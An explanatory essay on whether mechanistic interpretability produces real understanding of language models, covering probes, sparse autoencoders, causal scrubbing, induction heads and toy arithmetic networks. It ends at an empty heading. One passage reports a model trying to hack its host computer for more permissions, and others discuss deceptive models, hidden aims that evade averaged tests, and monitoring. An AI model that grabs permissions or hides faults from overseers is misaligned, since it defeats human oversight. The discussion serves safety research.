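# Does interpretability research on large language models produce real understanding?

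## What interpretability research does and what is disputed

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its answers. The field exists because nobody writes a large language model by hand. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. They can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 contributors, observes that they almost never understand them. Researchers can, however, inspect all of those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers have nothing like this access to a brain. Most of the dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries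 to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform.

In a typical result, a researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model processes text about lying, and labels it "deception". Another researcher draws a diagram of how a few dozen parts of a model pass information along to answer one kind of question. The label may fit the examples the researcher looked at but fail on others, and the diagram may show a real route through the network but miss several more. Even if both are accurate, they may be of little help to someone who must decide whether the model is safe to release. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay, recounts a talk on the subject after which a listener told the speaker, "I don't understand, what's the point of doing this?"

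### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In a large model, each vector contains thousands of numbers, and one can picture it as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with that many dimensions. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every vector and adds it to that vector. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream.

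Two kinds of component compute the updates. Attention moves information between positions. In "the cat slept because it was tired", an attention head (one of many that work side by side in a layer) may give the word "cat" a heavy weight when it computes the update for "it", and copy information across. The weight depends on how well a vector computed at "it", the query, matches one computed at "cat", the key. What the head copies is a further vector, the value. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple function (one that turns negative numbers into zero, for instance), and multiplies by a second table. The numbers in the middle are what people usually mean by the model's neurons. For layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, the whole step is

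$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Researchers mainly study activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Activations differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the first vector and all the updates, and researchers can ask how much each part contributed. They have to interpret the answer with some care, because later parts compute their updates from the output of earlier parts.

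### Why a neuron is not a concept

When researchers tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, looking for a neuron for cats, another for chairs, and so on, they found that a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. They call such neurons polysemantic.

The blog Astral Codex Ten uses three neurons to explain how a single neuron could come to respond to unrelated concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 fire together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread", which gives the vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Someone who watches only neuron 1 will see it fire for both cats and chairs and won't be able to tell what it means. Each concept is represented by a combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations.

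So far the network stores three concepts in three neurons. Suppose it adds a fourth, "rain", as (1, 0, 0). It now stores more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Some activations are now ambiguous, since (2, 1, 1) could be a cat and a chair together or one part bread with two parts rain. If only one concept is active at a time, there is no confusion, because each of the four has its own direction. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, where an enormous number of directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, so several concepts can be active at once with little interference.

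Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction or pattern in the activations that they take to stand for one concept. Much of the dispute is about whether these patterns do stand for single concepts. The theory behind features is also less settled than its popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. They also list evidence that some concepts do not correspond to straight directions.

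### The basic tools

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. The testing has often been weak, and Barez and colleagues complain that the field frequently validates its methods by whether they seem intuitively plausible. The tools below serve different steps, but most can be illustrated with a prompt that asks for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The answer, the euro, depends on the country being France, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. If the model identifies France as an intermediate step, its activations should contain some trace of it.

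A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. For example, to detect whether a prompt involves France, they collect activations $h$ from prompts that do and prompts that do not, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the first group and low for the second. A probe that succeeds on new prompts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. A network detects snouts, fur and eyes in the layers just before the one that detects dog heads. A probe on one of those earlier layers will pick out dog heads very accurately, so a researcher could easily conclude that the layer itself detects dog heads, when it detects only these simpler features.

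A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to get around this. It is a second network, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It has an encoding and a decoding step:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z.$$

The code $z$ is several times longer than $h$, but almost all its entries are zero, because the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and training discourages positive ones. Each nonzero entry gives the strength of one feature. To decode, the SAE multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction,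 the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This formula doesn't refer to meaning, so a person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is strongest and guessing what they have in common. A label such as "deception" is one of these guesses, and closer checks have shown that some of them are much too simple.

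Explaining a model also requires describing how its features and neurons work together. Researchers can draw the model's whole computation as a diagram in which the nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features and the lines show how information flows between them. A circuit is a part of that diagram that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, it might run from the words "Eiffel Tower" to a feature for France and on to the word "euro". A well-known real circuit consists of two attention heads that continue repeated sequences. After A B C A, for example, they raise the probability of B.

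To test whether a part of a model matters, researchers can ablate it. They remove its contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure what changes. If the model still answers "euro" after they ablate a supposed France feature, ablation alone cannot show whether the model did not need that feature or has another route to the same information.

Activation patching is more specific, since it swaps one piece of content for another. The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt about the Great Wall of China, saves the activations at a chosen layer and position, inserts them into the Eiffel Tower run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The effect is

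$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ measures the behaviour of interest, for example the gap between the scores for "euro" and "yuan". A large $s$ means that the model's answer depends on what the patched activations carry. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a related experiment, in which they inserted "China" directly where Claude's activations represented "France". According to Astral Codex Ten, Claude then answered for the wrong country.

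Steering adds a direction $v$ to a model's activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A common way to obtain $v$ is to take the average activations over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over similar prompts it answers. Adding this direction makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, and it is useful for controlling a model. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally comes to refuse, because an outside push can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

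### Three questions in one dispute

Critics who say interpretability "does not work" may mean that its explanations are false, that they cover too little, or that they will come too late. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

Whether an explanation is true depends on whether it matches what the model computes, a property researchers call faithfulness. A label for a feature inside a model can describe the feature's subject matter correctly but be a poor guide to what the feature does. Astral Codex Ten describes an apparent example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Researchers found active features that they associated with security risks and unsafe code, but blocking those features made the model more aggressive. The blog's explanation is that the features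 also took part in reasoning of the form "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it."

A correct explanation can still cover too little of a model's behaviour. A researcher may correctly find that one MLP retrieves a fact about Paris without knowing what other parts of the model contribute to the same answer. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, though they cite no study for the figure. That would be enough for many purposes, but AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, may need far more, since the danger could lie in the unexplained part. Olah gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the kind of claim needed for safety. This claim covers worst cases, including situations unlike any in the training data, and he tentatively suggests a way to support it that starts with finding a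 complete set of the model's features. Researchers who want only to solve particular safety tasks accept less complete explanations than those who hope to reverse-engineer whole networks.

Whether explanations arrive in time to be useful depends on how fast the models change, a factor outside the research itself. Researchers could produce faithful explanations, extend them steadily, and still finish after the decisions their work was meant to inform. It is also unclear how much of the work carries over from one model to the next. Barez and colleagues warn that if different models share only general computational patterns, even a complete account of one might not apply to others.

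The best-known positions in the dispute emphasise different questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to provide insight into the behaviour of AI systems, and they blame a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. Amodei (2025) writes in *The urgency of interpretability* that recent findings may lead to something like an MRI scan for AI, but he worries that models' capabilities are growing faster than the means of understanding them. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a stake in the research. Olah, who is more optimistic, expects that careful study of small circuits can establish whether statements about a network are true, and so give interpretability a foundation for checking larger claims, though he calls these ideas extremely speculative.

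## What would count as understanding a model

People can agree on what an interpretability experiment found and still disagree about whether it counts as understanding, because they hold explanations to different standards. Under the weakest standard, an explanation only has to make sense to a reader. Under stronger ones, it has to predict what the model will do, remain accurate when researchers alter the model's internals, or replace some of those internals without making the model perform worse. The strongest standard also requires that the explanation leave out nothing that matters.

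### Labels and predictions

A label such as "mentions of France" is easy to read, and researchers can check whether different people understand it the same way. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. But people can agree on a wrong label, especially if they have all seen the same few examples.

Prediction is a harder test of an explanation. One group of people sees the explanation, another doesn't, and both predict what the model will do on inputs not used to write it. The survey defines the explanation's utility as the first group's accuracy minus the second group's.

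If the difference is zero, the explanation has added nothing to what people could guess without it. A positive difference shows that the explanation is useful, but the explanation may still describe the wrong mechanism. For example, a model could work out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times or by looking it up in a memorised table. Both accounts predict 42, and their predictions differ only for numbers too large for the table.

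*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. Mechanistic interpretability researchers seek explanatory faithfulness, and they have to intervene inside the network to test for it.

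### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Suppose a researcher claims that a set of parts $S$ produces a behaviour $B$, which a set of prompts $x$ represents. Let $f_\theta$ be the model and $M$ a measure of how well it performs the behaviour. The researcher can replace the activations of $S$ with reference values $\tilde h_S$, such as averages, or leave $S$ alone and replace everything outside it, written $\bar S$. Barez and colleagues turn the results into three scores:

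$$\mathrm{Necessity}(S,B) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x))\big]}$$

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}(S,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x_{[\bar S\leftarrow \tilde h_{\bar S}]}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[M(f_\theta(x))\big]}$$

$$\mathrm{Specificity}(S,B) = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'\in\mathcal{B}} |s(S,B')|}$$

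Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts, $s(S,B)$ is the average drop in $M$ when the researcher replaces $S$, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains the target behaviour and some control behaviours. Suppose a model continues repeated sequences correctly 80% of the time. If ablating two attention heads cuts this to 20%, their necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If accuracy is 40% with only those two heads intact, their sufficiency is 40/80 = 0.5. If the ablation also lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on each of two unrelated tasks, the specificity is 60/(60 + 20 + 20) = 0.6.

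A part can be important even if its necessity score is low. On a yes-or-no task, a model with no relevant ability still gets half the answers right, so when $M$ is accuracy, even a vital part will rarely score above 0.5. The score can also be too low because other parts compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, for example, a later layer took over from ablated attention heads. The whole network is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a circuit is only interesting if it is small. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* therefore includes minimality among its formal criteria, along with preserving the behaviour and localising it.

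The three scores together make up causal validity, one of five dimensions on which Barez and colleagues want researchers to evaluate interpretability methods. Attribution faithfulness is how well the importance scores a method assigns to parts of a model match the effects of intervening on those parts. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the identified parts account for. Stability is whether a finding survives changes that should make no difference, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt. Human interpretability is measured by testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors, and whether they agree on what the explanation means.

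The survey recommends that researchers report all five, because they often present a method using the examples and metrics on which it does well. It also acknowledges that pass marks may be arbitrary, since there is no theory for deciding whether a sufficiency of 0.8 is good enough.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass tests of necessity and sufficiency even when the explanation of how it works is wrong, because the tests show that certain parts matter but do not check what each part computes. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter procedure in *Causal Scrubbing*. If an explanation is right, many of the model's activations should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps them all at once and measures how much the model's performance drops.

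Their example is a small network that takes in three numbers. A researcher believes that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D registers whether at least one check succeeded. The researcher believes the third number and part C are irrelevant. The test runs as follows, with numbers added here for illustration.

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). D should register "yes".
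2. Work backwards from the output. Any other input that makes D register "yes" should serve equally well, so draw one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
3. Go to the parts that feed D. On (8, 0, 4), A should register "yes" and B "no". For A, draw any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, draw any input whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 6).
4. Give A the 4, and take its other two numbers from a random input. Give B the 3, and do the same. Run C on yet another random input.
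5. Compute D and the output from this mixture, and compare the output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7). Repeat many times and average the loss, a measure of the network's error.

By the end the network is working on pieces of five different inputs. If the researcher is right, it should perform as well as before. If A secretly depends on the third number, the swaps will scramble that information and the loss will rise. The usual summary is the share of performance recovered,

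$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where the baseline is the loss with the relevant information destroyed. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm.

A researcher who calls C irrelevant means only that it carries no information the task needs. The procedure tests this claim by replacing C's activations with activations from other inputs, instead of zeros or averages. Setting C to zero could break the network even if the claim is true, because later parts have never received such values.

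Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The team believed that three attention heads did the important computation. Two checked that the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. A hypothesis that specified how the first two heads worked recovered 88% of performance, and one that specified how the third worked recovered 84%. A hypothesis that specified both recovered 72%. Scores tend to fall as hypotheses become more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows no swaps and recovers 100%, so a percentage means little unless it is reported with the hypothesis tested.

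Even a high score does not prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show which one a part of the model detects. It also has trouble with continuous quantities, because it swaps only activations whose labels match exactly. A wrong explanation can even score higher because of what it omits. Some models have parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead, and these parts only hurt performance on examples where the rule works. Someone who overlooks these parts will scramble them during the test and overestimate how much the rule explains.

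*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a related theory, in which an explanation is a simpler algorithm that faithfully tracks the network's details. Experiments used with this theory include swaps that should change the output as the explanation predicts, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged.

A few months after publication, one of Redwood's researchers commented that a score of 95% would have looked like rough confirmation, but that they could not tell whether their much lower scores meant "mostly right" or "basically wrong". Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the work's main contribution had been negative results, which persuaded the team to give up interpretability research. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything in a model larger than a toy. Another commenter replied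 that some explanations of toy models had held up well under similar tests, which doesn't contradict Shlegeris because his claim was about larger models.

### Replacing activations with their explanations

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding networks. To test a circuit, he proposes that researchers use causal scrubbing or a successor method to show that the circuit is necessary and sufficient, with no loss of performance. To test an explanation of a feature, they should use it to predict when and how strongly the feature is active, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and show that the model performs as well as before.

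The feature test is much more demanding than judging that a label fits. For a feature labelled "European countries", someone who has only the label must predict the feature's strength at every token, including "Turkey", "the Continent" and the thousands of tokens where it should be zero. If the feature is also weakly active on the text of wine labels, and the model uses that activity, substituting the predicted values for the real ones will make the model's output worse. A researcher who replaces many features at once will also see whether small errors add up through the layers.

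If a model behaves the same after these substitutions, the result supports a claim only about the inputs tested. To claim more, a researcher needs grounds for saying that nothing else in the model matters, on these inputs or on others. There is no accepted test for this. One proposal, surprise accounting, measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence given the explanation.

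Gao admits that his two tests are imperfect, but says that this isn't what holds the field back. The strongest metrics he and his colleagues can think of give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers have to use weaker ones. This is one insider's judgement, and he gives no table of results to support it. He finds it hopeful, because a field with a long way to go on its own metrics can at least measure progress. But he also sees that it discourages rigour, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test will often get a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. His team's own circuits, which he considers a large advance, passed a test weaker than full causal scrubbing.

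### Induction heads as a test case

Attention heads that continue repeated sequences are among the best-studied mechanisms in language models, so they are a fair example of what researchers can establish. After A B C A B, a model that detects the repetition should predict C. In the textbook account, a previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries the information that B came just before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the final B forms a query that matches this information, attends to C, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

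Several kinds of evidence support this outline for a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Barez and colleagues report that ablating the induction heads impairs the model's use of earlier text, that these heads depend on previous-token heads, and that they appear abruptly in training just as the model gets better at using earlier text. The explanation looks good by the standard of necessity and sufficiency.

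Redwood's companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied the stricter test to the same account. The model had two layers of eight heads each, and two of the 16 heads were clearly induction heads. The researchers used web text, keeping only passages that ended in a token after which induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. An explanation of the heads therefore has to account for this increase of 0.053.

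In the textbook account, induction heads form their queries from the current token alone, copy their values from the token they attend to, and get their keys only from the previous-token head. Tested together, these three claims recovered 35% of the gap. The researchers then loosened the account step by step.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
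| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run unaltered for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token; keys as in the three-token version | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

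The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because it makes more claims about what the heads do. The extra tokens make sense because an induction head may respond more strongly when two consecutive tokens match an earlier passage than when only one does. The textbook account doesn't allow for this difference.

Barez and colleagues describe the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in the small model. This is consistent with the 35% figure, because two heads wired in the textbook way are enough to continue a repeated sequence, but the heads in this trained model also used information from several other routes when processing ordinary text. A description of how a network could perform induction had been mistaken for a description of how this one does. Even the 86% figure applies only to the contribution of two heads, on a filtered sample of text, in a model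 with no MLPs.

Much less is established about large models. Barez and colleagues say that the core principle stays the same, but the added layers and MLPs make the mechanism more complex. A researcher can find heads with the right attention pattern, but the pattern alone does not show where the heads get their queries and keys, what else they do on other text, or which other parts could complete the sequence without them. It also does not explain when the model detects a repetition but does not continue it, which must happen constantly in a model that writes readable prose.

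### Why alignment sets a higher bar

In most sciences, an explanation can succeed despite gaps. A biologist who shows how insulin lowers blood sugar has explained something real even though other hormones are also involved, and an odd case is a reason to refine the theory. The claim "this model has no hidden aim" is different because it means that no mechanism in the model directs it toward such an aim on any input, so one unexplained part can make the claim false.

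The scores above are all averages over a dataset, so they can miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. An explanation that misses the misbehaviour entirely can still predict the model's behaviour correctly on 99.9999% of inputs. If the dataset doesn't include the rare input, the explanation can pass every test and the claim about hidden aims can still be wrong.

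A hidden aim is also easier to confirm than to rule out. One confirmed mechanism for deceiving users shows that a model can deceive, but finding none shows little unless the search was exhaustive. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël, the sceptic of the two, argues that looking at random pieces of a model cannot rule out deception. The obvious alternative is to go through every type of feature in the model. Olah tentatively suggests something close to this, but Charbel-Raphaël considers the procedure very poorly specified.

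Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the purpose. A rough explanation may be enough for steering or monitoring a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a far more precise one.

### Whether anyone can meet the bar

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the bar is probably out of reach, both because of the failed methods they list and because models are so large. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If an explanation that short could capture what the model does, they reason, developers could probably build a much smaller model that did the same. An explanation short enough to grasp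 must therefore leave out the long tail of cases that follow no simple rule, and these are often the dangerous ones.

This argument is convincing against the hope of explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but less convincing against longer explanations. Engineers understand operating systems that none of them could recite, because they can look up each part when they need it. Much of a model may also consist of stored facts, and a person can understand how a telephone directory works without learning the numbers. That comparison helps only if somebody has checked that the part of the model thought to store facts contains nothing else.

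Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more principled reply, arguing that scientific explanations are a kind of compression and that a network that handles new data well must have picked up regularities, which can be compressed. But they accept that networks also memorise answers and sometimes rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. A short description may also be unintelligible, as a zip file is to most people. The model might use what they call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but nobody can translate into human terms.

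So the research programme assumes what they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, everything important to the behaviour of a sufficiently similar intelligence is understandable to humans, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, most of it is. They offer no argument for either form and ask others to formalise and prove them. The weak form would be enough for science, but the claim that a model has no hidden aim seems to need the strong one, since the aim could be in the part that nobody can understand.

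In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists are not discouraged. The comparison is a fair reason to try, since researchers can inspect a network so freely. But nobody designed the algorithms that networks learn in training. Biologists also rarely have to certify that an organism contains no unknown mechanism of a certain kind, and doctors test new drugs on patients because knowing the mechanism is not enough.

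In a comment on Gao's post, a reader who supports most of the research Gao favours asked what "full understanding" could mean, and considered three possibilities. The first is that a person could answer any question about the model. The reader thought this impossible, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold. The second is that a person could answer any one question, given enough time to study the relevant parts. But to be certain of even one answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing all the detail. The third is that a person could give answers that are uncertain but much more reliable than those from other methods. The reader had once been more hopeful about this, but had found that self-repair, and attention heads that push against the correct answer, make it hard in practice. Aiming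 only for greater reliability is also hardly different in kind from the pragmatic research that Gao contrasts with his own.

Another reader, a mathematician, suggested that researchers might explain a model separately on each of many small sets of inputs and find that no single explanation covers them all. Gao writes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but he defends the attempt as a big bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

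### What partial understanding can support

If complete understanding is out of reach, researchers can still make smaller claims. They can say that a certain direction influences refusals on a given set of prompts, or that a monitor caught a specific share of known cases of deception. Such claims have a stated scope, so others can check them, and an unexplained part elsewhere in the model doesn't make them false. Shlegeris recommends this approach. He wants researchers who use a model's internals to show that their methods help with some practical task, and to stop trying to score how faithful their explanations are.

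*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes a similar argument about safety. The first AI systems powerful enough to transform society will probably be much easier to evaluate and control than a superintelligence, but they could still be very dangerous if nobody checks them. A method that makes them safer is worth having even if it would fail later. The essay treats interpretability as only one of several reasonable methods, and suggests starting by monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

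Another reader of Gao's post sees a limit to this approach. Developers who find a warning sign inside a model will want to get rid of it. If they train against the sign, or keep choosing versions that show less of it, they may end up with a model that has the same fault in a form they can't detect, though choosing between versions should cause this more slowly. The reader hopes the more ambitious kind of research will show developers why a fault arises, so they can correct it at the source.

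## Tiny networks taken apart completely

The case for aiming at full understanding rests partly on a few tiny networks that researchers have taken apart more or less completely. Each does one job, such as adding two numbers or finding the second-largest number in a list. Researchers know the right answers, so they can check an explanation far more thoroughly than they could in a language model.

### Addition as rotation

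Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as the hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned this task and reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm.

The networks turn addition into rotation. They represent each number as an angle, add the two angles, and look for the answer whose angle matches the total. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps for inputs $a$ and $b$, a modulus $p$ and a handful of frequencies $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$:

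1. The embedding, which looks up a vector for each input, supplies $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, and the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total, using the school identities
$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b),$$
$$\sin(\omega_k(a+b)) = \sin(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) + \cos(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b).$$
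3. The output weights use a similar identity to give every candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$, added up over the frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high. For $p=113$, the answer next to the right one scores 0.998 with $k=1$, but −0.61 with $k=40$. Each frequency gives some wrong answers a high score, but those answers differ from one frequency to another, so only the right answer scores well on all of them. The networks used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

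Nanda and colleagues found the waves that this algorithm needs in both the weights and the activations. They also rewrote the network's internal signals as sums of waves and removed some of the frequencies, and the results were consistent with the algorithm.

Their explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training. Networks that learn modular addition often memorise the training examples first and fail on new sums for a long time, then improve suddenly, which researchers call grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for, they could measure how much of the algorithm was present at each moment, which the network's answers alone could not reveal. The algorithm grew gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. The sudden improvement came later, as the network got rid of the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

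Even for these tiny networks, the completeness of the explanation is partly assumed. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* hypothesises that only the rotation algorithm and the memorised answers matter for the network's loss.

### Similar networks, different algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same algorithm. It called the rotation algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, in networks trained on the same task with slightly different settings.

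The Clock has to multiply cosines together, which is awkward for a network without ordinary attention. The Pizza only adds the two vectors. On a circle, the sum points halfway between them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b\\ \sin\omega a + \sin\omega b\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

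The direction of the sum gives half of $a+b$, except that it reverses when the factor in front is negative. Taking absolute values cancels the reversal, and two ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value. But when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, the two vectors nearly cancel. That frequency then carries almost no information, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies. A Pizza network's confidence, unlike a Clock network's, should therefore depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$.

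Both kinds of network get the sums right, and both contain waves. A researcher who had read the first paper and stopped after finding the waves would have mistaken a Pizza network for a Clock network. Some networks ran both algorithms side by side, and others did something more complicated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that one abstract algorithm covers all of these networks. If so, the disagreement was partly about how much detail to use in describing the computation, but that doesn't help a researcher who needs to know exactly what a particular network does.

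For some time, researchers couldn't find a simple algorithm for modular multiplication. Small transformers grok this task too, but earlier analyses found nearly every frequency in use and suggested a different, less interpretable method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used the standard Fourier transform. That transform suits addition, but multiplication has its own, which relies on the fact that multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 are 3 to the powers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Multiplying 6 by 4 therefore means adding the exponents 3 and 4 to get 7, which wraps around at 6 to give 1, and 3 to the power 1 is 3. This matches the direct calculation, since 24 is 3 more than a multiple of 7. Under this transform, the network uses few frequencies, its neurons fall into clean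 groups, and its algorithm is just addition of the exponents.

This is encouraging, because a network that seemed hopeless to interpret turned out to be simple. But the researchers knew what to look for from a well-developed branch of mathematics, and no such theory exists for most of what language models do.

### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Clock arithmetic is one example of a group, a collection of operations in which doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The ways of shuffling five cards form another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposed that networks trained on groups use a general version of the Clock. Mathematicians can represent each operation as a matrix, such as a rotation matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. On this account, the network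 multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, then picks the $c$ whose matrix best matches the product.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2024) took apart networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards and reported a different algorithm. In their account, the neurons track cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of shuffles. One block might contain every shuffle that moves the first card to third place. If the first shuffle does that and the second moves the card in third place to fifth, together they move the first card to fifth place. Enough such partial facts determine the whole result.

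The two accounts are hard to tell apart from correlations alone, because a neuron that tracks a coset, or block of shuffles, will also correlate with entries in the matrices. So a researcher who expects matrices can find evidence of them in a network that uses cosets. Both teams studied a small network on a task that mathematicians understand perfectly, and they still disagreed about the mechanism.

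### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

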